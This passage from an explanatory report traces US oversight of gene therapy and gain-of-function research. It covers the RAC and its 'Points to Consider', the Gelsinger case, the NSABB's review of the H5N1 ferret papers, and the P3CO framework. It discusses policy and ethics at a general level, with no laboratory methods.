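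| The successor to the President's Commission | Could consider gene splicing together with other medical developments | A crowded agenda, and a tendency to neglect subjects outside bioethics, such as patents |

Besides independence from NIH, the commissioners wanted the new body to have at least their own power to make agencies respond publicly to recommendations.

NIH adopted part of the third option. It kept the RAC as an advisory committee to the NIH director and made it responsible for the ethics of human gene therapy. Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi (2021) trace the steps in *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*. The RAC agreed in April 1983 to help NIH respond to *Splicing Life*, and a working group recommended that the RAC oversee the first trials. James Wyngaarden, the NIH director, approved the plan in April 1984. Several leaders in Congress had been calling for a new agency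 to regulate human genetics, and the RAC's offer forestalled it.

### The "Points to Consider"

LeRoy Walters chaired the new Working Group on Human Gene Therapy. It had four laboratory scientists, three clinicians, three ethicists, three lawyers and two experts on public policy. Its members included Alexander Capron, who had run the staff of the President's Commission, and Arno Motulsky, who had been one of the commissioners. The group would review each proposal and advise the full RAC, which would then advise the NIH director.

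One of the laboratory scientists was W. French Anderson of NIH, who later helped run the first approved attempt at gene therapy. He was helping to write the rules for his own kind of research. His expertise was useful, but the committee had brought in ethicists and lawyers partly so that people like him would not make these decisions alone.

In October 1984, the group began work on a list of questions for investigators, the "Points to Consider". An early draft included questions about possible side effects and about the cost of gene therapy compared with other treatments, according to the Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter. The finished list had more than 100 questions on science and ethics, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014). NIH required the researchers it funded to answer the questions, but never wrote that requirement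 into federal regulations.

By the spring of 1985 the group had received 15 public comments, mostly on minor technical matters, and still had no statement on germline changes. Three members drafted one over lunch on 1 April: Susan Gottesman, a laboratory scientist; James Childress, an ethicist; and Capron, a lawyer. They began by writing that people usually distinguish between somatic and germline changes. Anderson suggested saying that people should distinguish between them, and the group agreed. The key sentence in the version approved by the RAC in May said that the RAC "will not, at present, entertain proposals for germ-line alterations".

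The sentence gave somatic gene therapy some political protection. In June 1983 the activist Jeremy Rifkin had published a letter against germline engineering. Its signers included 51 religious leaders and theologians, and Senator Mark Hatfield had it entered in the Congressional Record. Walters and colleagues write that the group wanted a "safe haven" for research on treatments that would not affect a patient's children.

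Like the organisers of Asilomar, the RAC had made its task easier by setting aside the subject on which people disagreed most. By then, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, religious, civic, scientific and medical groups had accepted somatic gene therapy in principle. The remaining questions were when it was safe enough to begin, who should receive it and what to tell them. These were ethical questions that doctors and lawyers already knew how to discuss. Unlike the Asilomar organisers, the RAC stated publicly what it was excluding and left itself room to reconsider.

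### The first trials

Steven Rosenberg, a cancer researcher at NIH, submitted the first protocol that the RAC approved. His team would add a marker gene to patients' immune cells to track those cells in the body. The marker was not meant to treat anyone.

Rosenberg recalls the review in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*. The RAC was divided, and in October 1988 Wyngaarden decided he wanted a unanimous recommendation. Rosenberg found this strange, because even his own group almost never agreed unanimously on a contentious question. His team supplied more data, and in December the RAC voted 13 to 0 in favour, with one abstention. Then Rifkin sued, arguing that the review had been inadequate. Many disabled people came to a chaotic RAC meeting to support him. NIH settled the case after several months, and the team treated the first patient on 22 May 1989.

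The Institute of Medicine instead attributes the slow approval to the investigators' reluctance to provide safety data that the RAC had requested, because they feared that providing it would hurt their chances of publication. If so, part of the delay came from an ordinary safety question and the investigators' caution. The director's demand for unanimity and the lawsuit added to the delay, but neither was the RAC's decision.

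In 1990, Michael Blaese, Anderson and their colleagues made the first approved attempt at treatment at NIH. The disease was severe combined immunodeficiency, which is inherited and leaves children almost defenceless against infection.

Investigators had to send the RAC their protocol with answers to the "Points to Consider". Members could question the science, the safety data and the consent form, and suggest better protection for health workers and people in close contact with the patient. The investigator gave a 15- to 20-minute presentation at a public meeting and answered questions. The RAC then sent its findings to the investigator and the local committees. The correspondence was public, so other teams could learn from the criticism.

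Under this procedure, one committee considered the safety and ethics questions that the system had separated in Cline's case. It could ask both whether a virus might escape into a hospital ward and whether the patient understood that risk. The IRB and the institutional biosafety committee (IBC) still had to approve each trial.

### Overlap with the Food and Drug Administration

The main duplication was with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medicines. The FDA first claimed authority over gene therapy in 1984, the year the RAC's working group began. It published its own "Points to Consider" in 1991. By 1993, it had reviewed hundreds of proposals for cell and gene therapy research.

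The FDA's rules applied to every gene therapy trial, whoever paid for it, and the agency could legally stop a trial. The RAC's authority depended on NIH funding, but it met in public and discussed social questions. The FDA reviewed applications in private, partly to protect companies' secrets.

A growing number of similar protocols strained the RAC in the early 1990s, and in 1993 it introduced a faster procedure for some of them. In 1995 a committee appointed by the NIH director advised that gene therapy still deserved public scrutiny, but that the RAC should concentrate on trials that raised special concerns, such as those using a new vector.

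In 1996, NIH director Harold Varmus, who had been one of the laboratory scientists in the original working group, proposed abolishing the RAC. In its notice, NIH explained that it had given up oversight of other parts of recombinant DNA research as they "reached maturity", and that the FDA could approve the trials. The American Society for Microbiology was among those who opposed the plan.

NIH kept the RAC but ended its power to approve or reject individual protocols. NIH-funded institutions still had to submit their trial protocols to the RAC, which discussed some of them in public, but no one had to follow its recommendations. The share of protocols it reviewed publicly fell from 100 percent in 1992 to 37 percent in 2002 and 20 percent in 2012.

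### Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger died in 1999 in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disorder in which ammonia can build up in the blood, but he was relatively healthy when he joined. Investigations found problems with the reporting of serious adverse events in the trial and with the researchers' financial interests. They also found that the FDA had not adequately shared information with NIH and the RAC.

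The reporting problem went beyond Pennsylvania. An adverse event is any harm to a participant during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. The Institute of Medicine writes that many gene therapy investigators had been sending the required adverse event reports to the FDA but not to NIH. The public committee therefore lacked information that the confidential regulator had.

The joint system had a serious weakness. Bringing ethicists and scientists together could help them judge a risk, but only if someone told them about it. IBCs had the same problem when scientists did not report their experiments. The RAC started reviewing adverse events in the early 1990s at the request of one of its members, so it had recognised their importance well before Gelsinger's death.

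In 2000 NIH moved the RAC's public review ahead of the local committees' decisions so that the committees could use its advice. This also settled who should go first, which was part of the question that had held up Cline's proposal. In 2004 NIH and the FDA opened a shared database of trials and adverse events. A group of clinicians from the RAC met every quarter to look for patterns across trials. A local committee could easily have missed these patterns because it saw only its own institution's patients.

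### The end of the RAC

NIH later asked the Institute of Medicine whether the RAC was still needed. In December 2013, the institute's committee concluded that most individual reviews no longer added anything to the existing system and might be holding up research, according to Medical Xpress' *New IOM report assesses oversight of clinical gene transfer protocols* (2013). It thought gene therapy was usually no longer novel or controversial enough to justify individual reviews.

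But the committee also recommended that NIH consider a similar process for human research with any emerging technology. It had found that gene therapy's risks resembled those of other new fields, and that only gene therapy had an additional review body. It mainly objected to choosing trials for special review because they used a particular technique, and did not argue that safety and ethics should go to separate committees.

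NIH ended the RAC's protocol reviews in April 2019 and renamed it the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC), as BioCentury's *RAC reborn as NExTRAC to advise NIH on safety, ethics* (2019) reported. The new committee advised on broad subjects. Its 2021 report covered gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. NIH had asked whether laboratory safety guidance was adequate and what it would take to release such organisms safely and ethically. NExTRAC still handled both safety and ethics, but its work was closer to a bioethics commission's than to the old RAC's.

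NExTRAC lasted about six years. Its members learned in May 2025 that NIH was closing it, according to a news report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* (Abrams, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, dates the termination to June and says the official reason was cost-cutting. The committee's charter put its annual cost at about $421,000, including staff.

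The members met for the last time on 29 September 2025. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, praised their work and told them the closure did not mean he was less committed to seeking advice. In December NIH (2025) accepted their final recommendations, on involving the public in clinical research.

The official record is confusing. NIH filed a new two-year charter for NExTRAC only five days before that meeting. Federal advisory committees need a current charter to meet, so NIH may have renewed it just to let the committee finish. NIH's web page for the committee, *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)*, still presents it as an existing body.

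### Was the RAC a good model?

In his 2000 foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, Walters called the RAC's early work on recombinant DNA and gene therapy "an excellent model for the responsible introduction of a new technology". He thought the model would also suit other fields, such as transplanting animal organs into people. He was praising his own work, since he had chaired the gene therapy group for all seven years it existed. He had also chaired the workshop that advised the Office of Technology Assessment on its 1984 paper, so some of the outside assessment was not fully independent of him either.

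Still, the timing supports him. The Office of Technology Assessment reported in December 1984 that no one had yet asked NIH for permission to begin a trial. The RAC published its questions in 1985 and approved its first protocol in 1988, so investigators could find out what it would ask before they designed their trials. The scientists at Asilomar, by contrast, had only a few days to write rules for experiments that others were waiting to start.

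The evidence for long delays is weaker. Rosenberg waited about seven months between Wyngaarden's decision and his first patient, partly because of a lawsuit. Later investigators had to satisfy several committees, which must have slowed them down. But the RAC was probably not the main reason patients waited so long for effective treatments. By the mid-1990s it had approved more than 100 protocols, and a panel convened by NIH found that none had definitively shown a clinical benefit. The panel blamed basic scientific problems, including poor vectors. The FDA had still not approved any gene therapy product by 2013, 17 years after the RAC lost its power to block a trial.

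The complaint about duplication is stronger, at least for the later years. Once the FDA had its own experts and many trials used familiar methods, another scientific review of each trial had limited value. The RAC could still add public discussion. Walters accepted that a minimal system makes sense if the main aim is to get products to market quickly. He thought a more open one was necessary if informing the public and protecting participants mattered equally.

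The ethicists' influence is harder to judge. They helped write the questions and the statement on germline changes, and committee members could ask for better consent forms. NIH officials credited the reviews with making trials safer and better designed, but they were describing their own programme. A stronger test would compare protocols and consent forms before and after review to determine whether the changes came from ethical or scientific questions.

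The statement on germline changes remained in force until 2019. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, cited it in 2015 as one of his reasons for not funding gene editing in human embryos. The statement applied only to research under NIH's rules, and it lost its practical effect when the RAC stopped reviewing protocols. Since 2016, Congress has also used an annual funding law to bar the FDA from accepting applications for trials that would produce heritable changes, which prevents such trials without any committee having to consider them.

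In 2021 Walters and his co-authors proposed two bodies for heritable gene editing instead of a new RAC. They called oversight by a funding agency's advisory committee "in many ways a historical anomaly". Under their plan a technical committee would advise the FDA on safety and effectiveness, while a bioethics commission appointed by the President would study the social and ethical questions. A proposal would need to pass both reviews, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services would make the final decision.

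Walters's change of approach is less of a reversal than it looks, because the two bodies had different tasks. The RAC mostly had to decide whether a particular trial of a broadly accepted kind of treatment should begin. The new commission would have to judge whether there was enough public agreement to allow heritable editing at all, a question the RAC had refused to take up. The plan would also avoid one fault of the old divided system, because the commission would receive the technical committee's findings and the Secretary would have to respond to the commission's advice within 180 days.

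## Who reviewed gain-of-function experiments before the 2014 funding pause?

The RAC reviewed both the safety and the ethics of gene therapy, but no committee had the same job for experiments that might make a virus more dangerous. Two teams altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. NIH, local committees, two journals and a national advisory board each reviewed some part of this work. The national board first saw it in autumn 2011, after the teams had finished the experiments and sent their papers to journals.

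Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new property or alters an existing one. Such changes also happen in nature. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022) describes the field as broad. The dispute is about a small part of it, in which scientists expect their experiments to make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. They usually do this work to learn how a pandemic might start.

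Dual-use research is legitimate work whose results could also help someone do harm. Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, told a Senate hearing that this was true almost any time "you even go near a microbe" (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Biological Security*, 2012). Officials therefore use a narrower category, dual-use research of concern. *Dual Use Research of Concern* (Patterson, 2012) defines it as life-science research reasonably expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply. The misuse must pose a significant threat, with broad consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Reviewers can easily disagree because they have to predict both what an experiment will find and what someone else might do with the results.

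### A question that no committee had to answer

A virologist might use ferrets to test whether an animal virus could start to spread between people. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC), such as the one at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, checks only that the research plan protects staff, the public, agriculture and the environment. An institutional review board (IRB) has no role, because it reviews research on human subjects. Even in human studies, federal regulations exclude the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge from the research risks an IRB considers.

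Since the anthrax attacks of 2001, laboratories have also had to register with the government before they can work with certain dangerous pathogens, known as select agents. These rules control who may handle the organism, but they do not require anyone to consider whether a more dangerous version should be created, or whether the knowledge would justify the risk to people outside the laboratory. Francis Black raised a similar question in 1973 when he remarked that cancer research might justify five or ten deaths.

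The National Academies noticed part of this gap. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Senate Committee Examines Biological Security and Dual-Use Research* (2012), they released *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* in 2003 in response to the attacks. The book, published in 2004, is usually called the Fink report, after the committee's chairman, the MIT geneticist Gerald Fink. It proposed building on the IBCs and the RAC by having them review seven kinds of experiment that might help someone make a weapon. It also proposed a national board to advise the government.

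IBCs were a practical choice for reviewing dual-use research because they already existed and their members understood microbes. But many were not doing their existing job well, and Edward Hammond warned against giving them this one too. The government created the national board in 2004 but did not require local dual-use reviews until a decade later.

### The NSABB

The new board was the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). In a public talk, *Biosafety, Compliance, and UW Influenza Research*, Moritz (2012), a compliance officer at Wisconsin, describes the board's charter as giving advice, guidance and leadership on the oversight of dual-use research. The board first met in 2005. By 2012 it had 23 voting members, appointed by the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and non-voting members from 15 federal agencies.

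The board seems to have had no members appointed as ethicists. In his *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (2012), Paul Keim, a geneticist and the board's acting chairman, listed scientists, lawyers, infectious disease experts, scientific editors and public health experts among its members, but no ethicists. Twenty-two members signed a statement in January 2012, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), and none gave an ethics centre as an affiliation. Most named only a university or company, so some may have had training in ethics.

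The board could not stop an experiment or a publication, and it depended on the government for its agenda. When a senator asked whether the board would help the White House review dual-use projects, Keim replied that the members did whatever the administration asked, and "we do not do anything they do not".

### Two papers on bird flu

Health authorities had recorded about 600 human H5N1 infections since 2003, and nearly 60 percent of those people had died. The virus rarely passed from one person to another. Yoshihiro Kawaoka at Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, both funded by the NIH, wanted to know whether that could change.

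| Review | When | What the reviewers had to consider | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, as funder | From 2006 | The proposals, with no specific check for dual use | Paid for both projects |
| Local institutions | When the teams sought funding | Biosafety at both; Wisconsin says it also considered dual use | Allowed both projects |
| *Nature* and *Science* | From August 2011 | Whether to publish | Accepted both papers after peer review, then held them |
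| NSABB, first review | October and November 2011 | Whether and how to communicate the results | Unanimously against full publication; a split vote in favour of shortened versions |
| NSABB, second review | 29–30 March 2012 | The same question about revised papers | Unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's; 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further changes |

NIH knew it was funding research on the pandemic potential of H5N1. In 2006 a panel at Fauci's institute had called for more work on how influenza spreads, and according to Moritz, the grant Kawaoka received that year was titled "The Pandemic Potential of H5N1 Influenza Viruses". According to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012), John Holdren, the White House science adviser, later wrote to a congressman that NIH reviewed its own laboratories' research for dual-use issues but had no such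 review for outside proposals when the two H5N1 teams applied. Their proposals had gone through several other stages of review.

Mellon (2012), who ran the University of Wisconsin's select-agent programme, reported in *H5N1 Merry-Go-Round* that the IBC and a campus Biosecurity Task Force had reviewed both biosafety and dual use when the researchers applied for funding. The task force included research deans, a lawyer, the campus police and the director of the university's health service. Mellon was describing his own system, and he did not explain how the reviewers had weighed the benefits against the chance of misuse.

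In Rotterdam, Fouchier had advised on the Dutch code of conduct for biosecurity, adopted in 2007. Koos van der Bruggen, who helped develop the code, said in The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* that Fouchier knew the code, used it when he started the project and was convinced that his work complied. In van der Bruggen's view, such a code makes scientists think about the issues but cannot determine whether a particular experiment is acceptable.

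The papers caused alarm only when the results were ready. Fouchier announced his at a conference in Malta on 12 September 2011. The ECDC's *Laboratory created A H5N1 viruses transmissible between ferrets* (2012) reports that both journals accepted their papers after peer review and revision. In their January statement, the NSABB's members credited the research teams, the journals and their peer reviewers, and the government with recognising the dual-use problem before publication.

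The government asked the NSABB to assess the potential for misuse and to weigh the risks and benefits of communicating the results, and the board had to work quickly. It concluded that the danger to the public was "of unusually high magnitude". It wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. On 30 November the board asked *Science* to remove those details, and the government announced the recommendation on 20 December. Mellon described the reaction at Wisconsin as "surprise and shock".

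The journals did not have to comply, but they waited. On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Kawaoka and Fouchier, agreed to stop the most disputed H5N1 experiments for 60 days. They kept extending the pause, which lasted until February 2013.

### Why the NSABB changed its mind

By March, both teams had revised their papers, and Fouchier had answered the members' questions for more than two hours. The majority decided that the new versions would not help anyone misuse the research in the near term and might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The six members who dissented on Fouchier's paper thought it would help someone misuse the research in the near term, according to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). They also doubted that the existing surveillance system could make much use of the results.

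Publishing a shortened paper had also proved difficult. The plan was to give the omitted details only to scientists and officials who needed them, but Holdren wrote that serious legal and procedural obstacles had prevented the government from setting this up in time. The board therefore had to consider what would happen if health officials abroad could not see the results. Countries where H5N1 was common shared virus samples with foreign laboratories, and the board feared that withholding useful information would damage this cooperation.

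Intelligence officials made a similar point in a classified briefing. Keim said the briefing left many members with the impression that publishing the papers in full would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, while holding them back would probably have undesirable political consequences. He told the Senate committee that it had greatly influenced the decision. But the members could not examine the underlying evidence and "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith".

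Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained in a letter to NIH that the meeting had been biased "toward finding a solution". He also objected to the choice of speakers. Keim agreed that the main speakers were the investigators and a collaborator, who all wanted the work published, but he thought experienced scientists could allow for this. Fauci rejected much of the letter and said Osterholm had not asked for other speakers.

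The new data justified a second look at the papers. It is harder to judge how much the data affected the result, because the board received them together with a warning about politics that it could not check. The board reversed its position, but Keim said that most of those who voted to publish were still troubled by the research.

In April, Collins (2012) announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that he and the Secretary of Health and Human Services accepted the advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. Fouchier first said he would ignore the Dutch government's demand that he apply for an export licence, though doing so could have meant up to six years in prison. He eventually applied, received the licence and published in *Science* that year. The Dutch government had legal power over publication, which the NSABB lacked, but it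 too intervened only after the experiments.

### Was the knowledge worth the risk?

Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, gave the senators a rough estimate of how many people could die. Seasonal influenza can infect a billion people in a year. If a virus that killed 60 percent of the people it infected spread that widely, 600 million would die. A virus a hundred times less lethal would still kill six million. These were worst cases, since no one knew whether a virus that spread between ferrets would spread between people, or how deadly it would be if it did.

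Inglesby doubted that the research would bring practical benefits soon, because few countries analysed the genes of bird viruses quickly enough to spot a warning sign, and farmers would have to kill infected flocks whatever mutations the virus carried. Fauci answered that science advances gradually and that NIH would do little research if it counted only short-term benefits. Inglesby accepted this for most basic science, but thought that experiments with such extreme risks should meet a higher standard.

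They disagreed partly about facts, such as how good surveillance was, and partly about how much danger people should accept for knowledge that might be useful later. The President's Commission had said in 1982 that technical experts could not settle the second kind of question alone. Neither NIH nor the local committees had been required to answer this one before the work began, and the government asked the NSABB only about publication.

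### Why the review came so late

The division between safety and ethics is one possible explanation, since IBCs and IRBs could each easily leave the larger question to someone else. But Wisconsin's reviewers say they looked beyond containment, and they still let the work go ahead, so a committee with a wider remit would not necessarily have objected.

Secrecy explains little of the delay. The purpose of Kawaoka's work was in the title of his grant, and Fouchier described his results at a conference before the NSABB saw them. Classified information did affect the board's second decision, but that decision came about six years after the funding began.

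Weak definitions are a better explanation. The NSABB's members wrote in January 2012 that attempts to define research of particular concern had suffered from "a lack of specificity" and a shortage of real examples. In March they added that no specific guidelines existed for deciding whether to do experiments like these. Fouchier believed he was following the Dutch code, which shows how much a general rule can leave to interpretation. According to van der Bruggen, Fouchier's team was also surprised that the experiment worked. But the teams had set out to learn whether the virus could become transmissible, so a reviewer could have asked at the start what would happen if it could.

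NIH was in the best position to ask. It already screened research in its own laboratories. According to the National Academies, the NSABB proposed a framework for overseeing dual-use research in 2007, but the government did not issue a general policy until 2012. NIH had an interest in work that its own advisers had called for, and Keim told the senators that there were "inherent conflicts of interest" between funding agencies and investigators. Erwin Chargaff made much the same complaint in the 1970s. But many scientists, including the NSABB's members, feared that too many rules would slow harmless work, so this does not prove that NIH delayed the policy to protect its research.

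The review therefore seems to have come late more because nothing required a dual-use check before funding than because safety and ethics oversight were separate. That separation had more effect on what the reviewers discussed. *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid 2016), an analysis by an Australian bioethicist, describes a widespread argument that scientists should not impose serious risks on the public without its consent or adequate input. The NSABB compared risks with benefits, but its task did not include deciding who was entitled to accept those risks for everyone else. Selgelid also writes that bioethicists were slow to join the debate, so the scientists were not solely responsible for the bioethicists' absence.

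President Obama's bioethics commission was active throughout the dispute, but no one appears to have asked it to take part. The NSABB listed the people it consulted in March 2012 as public health officials, influenza experts, journal editors, security experts and people who oversaw H5N1 research. None of the four witnesses at the Senate hearing represented the commission either. The commission had already considered engineered organisms in its 2010 report on the ethics of synthetic biology. It could not have stopped the experiments, but the researchers' pause gave it about a year to consider whether the work should resume.

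### The 2012 and 2014 policies

The government issued its first general policy on dual-use research on 29 March 2012, the day the NSABB began its second review. Federal agencies had to check the research they funded or conducted in three steps. They first looked for work with any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, then asked whether that work might have one of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily or a vaccine less effective. If so, they decided whether it met the full definition of dual-use research of concern. An agency could ask for changes to a risky project, add safety measures, ask the researchers to leave details out of a paper, classify the results or withdraw funding.

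Fauci's institute had already searched its records and found ten projects of concern, seven of them on influenza, among 381 outside grants and contracts. It found none among 404 projects in its own laboratories. With so few projects of concern, close review might not burden many scientists, though the institute was judging research it had chosen to fund.

The companion policy of September 2014 required universities and other institutions to review such work themselves. Wisconsin assigned the task to a subcommittee of five IBC members or trained consultants (Bernard and Moritz, 2015, *Dual Use Research of Concern DURC Subcommittee Policy*). This was close to what the Fink report had recommended ten years earlier. Inglesby had warned in 2012 that the committees would need new members, training and money because the work was new to them.

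### From misuse to accidents

Both policies mainly addressed misuse, but by 2014 many critics were more worried about accidents. The University of Wisconsin had two in 2013, a spill and a needle prick, both involving modified H5N1. The Intercept (2022) reports that NIH objected to the university's plan to quarantine exposed researchers at home and threatened to end the laboratory's grant unless the plan changed. NIH could be a strict regulator when it learned of a problem.

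Accidents in the government's own laboratories changed national policy. In the summer of 2014, officials disclosed that workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention might have been exposed to live anthrax. Old vials of smallpox turned up on the NIH campus, and a seemingly harmless influenza sample turned out to contain H5N1. These incidents were unrelated to the disputed ferret studies, but they showed again that well-funded laboratories with trained staff could lose track of dangerous organisms, and a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group pressed for limits on experiments that could create new pandemic viruses.

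In October 2014 the White House announced a pause in funding for research that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. SARS and MERS were not among the 15 agents in the 2012 policy, so the pause covered work that policy did not. The pause affected 18 projects, seven of which later received exemptions. PBS Wisconsin reports that it halted the H5N1 experiments at Kawaoka's university. The government asked the NSABB to advise on what to do next, and this time NIH also commissioned an ethical analysis from Selgelid.

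## Did adding ethics to gain-of-function review change decisions?

During the funding pause that began in October 2014, NIH commissioned two studies for the NSABB, one on the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research and one on its ethics. The government later made ethical justification a condition of funding for the most dangerous experiments. Reviewers applied the condition to four projects and turned down the riskiest parts of two, but nothing the government has published shows that ethics decided any of the four cases. The policy that replaced those rules in July 2026 has no such condition.

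### A thousand pages on risk and forty on ethics

NIH paid Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consulting firm, about $1.1 million for the roughly thousand-page *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016). It asked the firm to assess the research's benefits and the harm that could result from laboratory accidents, theft or misuse. It did not ask the firm to judge whether the benefits justified the risks.

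To assess the risk of accidents, the analysts modelled how an infection might escape a laboratory and spread, and compared altered viruses with natural ones. They mostly gave relative risks, because no one had good data on how often laboratory staff make mistakes. A reader could learn that an alteration made a virus several times riskier to work with, but not whether the natural virus was safe to study.

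The risk depended heavily on how researchers altered the virus. Making a bird flu virus or a coronavirus spread more easily among mammals could raise the risk considerably, while many other changes added little. Some of the research also had benefits that would be hard to get any other way. For example, vaccine makers need influenza strains that grow well in production, and drug developers needed a MERS virus that could make mice ill.

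The bioethicist Michael Selgelid, of Monash University, wrote the ethical analysis alone, in about 40 journal pages. NIH asked him to review the literature and develop a framework that the NSABB could use when it considered Gryphon's results. He proposed eight dimensions for comparing projects:

- how important the research is
- whether the expected benefits are in proportion to the risks
- whether the researchers have minimised the risks
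- whether anyone could manage the risks that remain
- whether the risks and benefits fall fairly on different people
- whether the decision is democratic
- how good the evidence is
- whether other countries have taken part in the decision

Selgelid treated these as matters of degree, not as tests that a project had to pass. The better a project did on them overall, the easier it was to justify.

Both studies reached the NSABB in draft around December 2015. Its working group circulated draft recommendations the same month, so the group can't have had long to consider either finished text.

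### What the NSABB took from each

In May 2016, the board published *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research*, which clearly shows Gryphon's influence. The board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight, and defined that part as experiments that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people.

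Selgelid's influence is harder to trace. The board agreed with him that scientific merit was not enough, and that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits do not justify their risks. It also made "ethically justifiable" one of eight principles for funding. But it wanted every project to satisfy all eight, whereas he had proposed judging projects on a scale, and it used its own list of ethical values. It did not explain how reviewers should weigh those values when they conflict, which is where a philosopher might have helped most.

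### The P3CO framework

In January 2017 the White House issued guidance based on the board's advice, and in December the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted it as the P3CO framework. P3CO stands for Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight. NIH lifted the funding pause at the same time. The framework covered proposals that would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, and HHS could fund one only if it met eight criteria:

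1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No equally effective method would answer the same question with less risk.
5. The investigator and the institution can do the work safely and respond quickly to accidents.
6. The researchers are likely to communicate the results responsibly.
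7. The type of funding lets the government manage the risks throughout the project.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The White House listed values for reviewers to consider under the last criterion, including justice, respect for persons, scientific freedom and avoiding harm. The NSABB had also named public participation, accountability and transparency as values for the decision process, but the criterion did not include them.

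The third criterion already covers much of what people mean by ethics, so the eighth would change a decision only in certain cases. Suppose an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills ten million people, which is ten expected deaths a year. Suppose it would also save 20 lives a year on average by speeding up a vaccine. Reviewers could approve it under the third criterion, but under the eighth they would also have to ask who would be saved and who would die. If the vaccine would mostly reach rich countries while an outbreak would kill mostly in poor ones, justice would count against the project even though, on average, it would save more lives than it took.

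NIH staff first decided which proposals to refer to a review group within HHS. The group assessed those proposals, and the funding institute made the final decision. HHS wanted the group to include people with expertise in ethics and law as well as in science, biosafety and biosecurity. But it did not publish the members' names or assessments, so outsiders could not tell whether an ethicist took part in a given review.

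### Four projects in seven years

The group reviewed only four projects, which ASPR's *Research Reviews* describes briefly. ASPR is the HHS agency for emergency preparedness.

| Referred | Project | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | Funded with changes |
| 2018 | Transmission of bird flu viruses in mammals | Funded with changes |
| 2019 | Part of a network of influenza research centres | Enhanced-pathogen work refused; the rest funded |
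| 2024 | Not public | Enhanced-pathogen work refused; none of the project funded |

The two projects from 2018 had passed scientific review in 2013, before the pause stopped the disputed experiments. *Science* reported in February 2019 that the projects belonged to Yoshihiro Kawaoka and Ron Fouchier, whose H5N1 papers had started the dispute. The reviewers asked for changes that would increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and concluded that no safer method would work as well. These points correspond to the third and fourth criteria. ASPR gives no ethical reason for approving the two projects. For the refusals, it says only that the work was "not acceptable for HHS funding as proposed".

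The review did change decisions, since all four projects had already passed scientific review and none went ahead exactly as proposed. The published record can't show whether the eighth criterion, on ethics, contributed. The reviewers may have discussed justice at length and described it in terms of risk and benefit, or they may have marked the criterion as met with little discussion once they had settled the other seven. HHS could have removed the doubt by publishing a short explanation under each criterion.

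### Why NIH referred so few

Few experiments met the definition. A pathogen had to be likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death, and it had to result from an enhancement. HHS excluded surveillance and vaccine development. When Anthony Fauci's institute searched its records in 2012, it found few projects even in the wider category of dual-use research of concern.

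Referral also depended on a prediction. NIH had to refer a proposal if it "reasonably anticipated" that the work would involve an enhanced pathogen. The Government Accountability Office found in January 2023 that HHS had not set a standard for what this phrase meant. Two officials could read the same proposal and disagree about whether to refer it, and if NIH decided against referral, the people with expertise in ethics never saw it.

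The HHS inspector general examined one such case that month. NIH had funded EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research organisation, to study bat coronaviruses, and EcoHealth had passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH decided the work was unlikely to create an enhanced pathogen and did not refer it, but added a condition to the grant about reporting unexpected viral growth. A progress report describing such growth arrived almost two years late, and NIH had not followed up when it was overdue. The inspector general's findings show how little NIH could learn about a project once it had decided against referral, though they do not establish that the work met the P3CO definition.

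The NSABB came to think its earlier definition was too narrow. *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science* (2023) recommended also covering moderately transmissible or virulent pathogens, removing the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccines, and making scientists and their institutions responsible for spotting such research early.

Many virologists thought this would do more harm than good. More than 150 of them signed *Virology under the Microscope* (Goodrum and colleagues, 2023), in which they argued that their field already had extensive oversight and that further restrictions could leave the world less prepared for the next pandemic. Wendy Barclay explains in *Establishing a blueprint for safe biosecurity research* that scientists can tell health authorities which viruses to watch by working out the steps an animal virus must take before it can spread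 among people. The virologists feared losing this benefit. On this view, the small number of referrals was a success because it spared ordinary research lengthy reviews.

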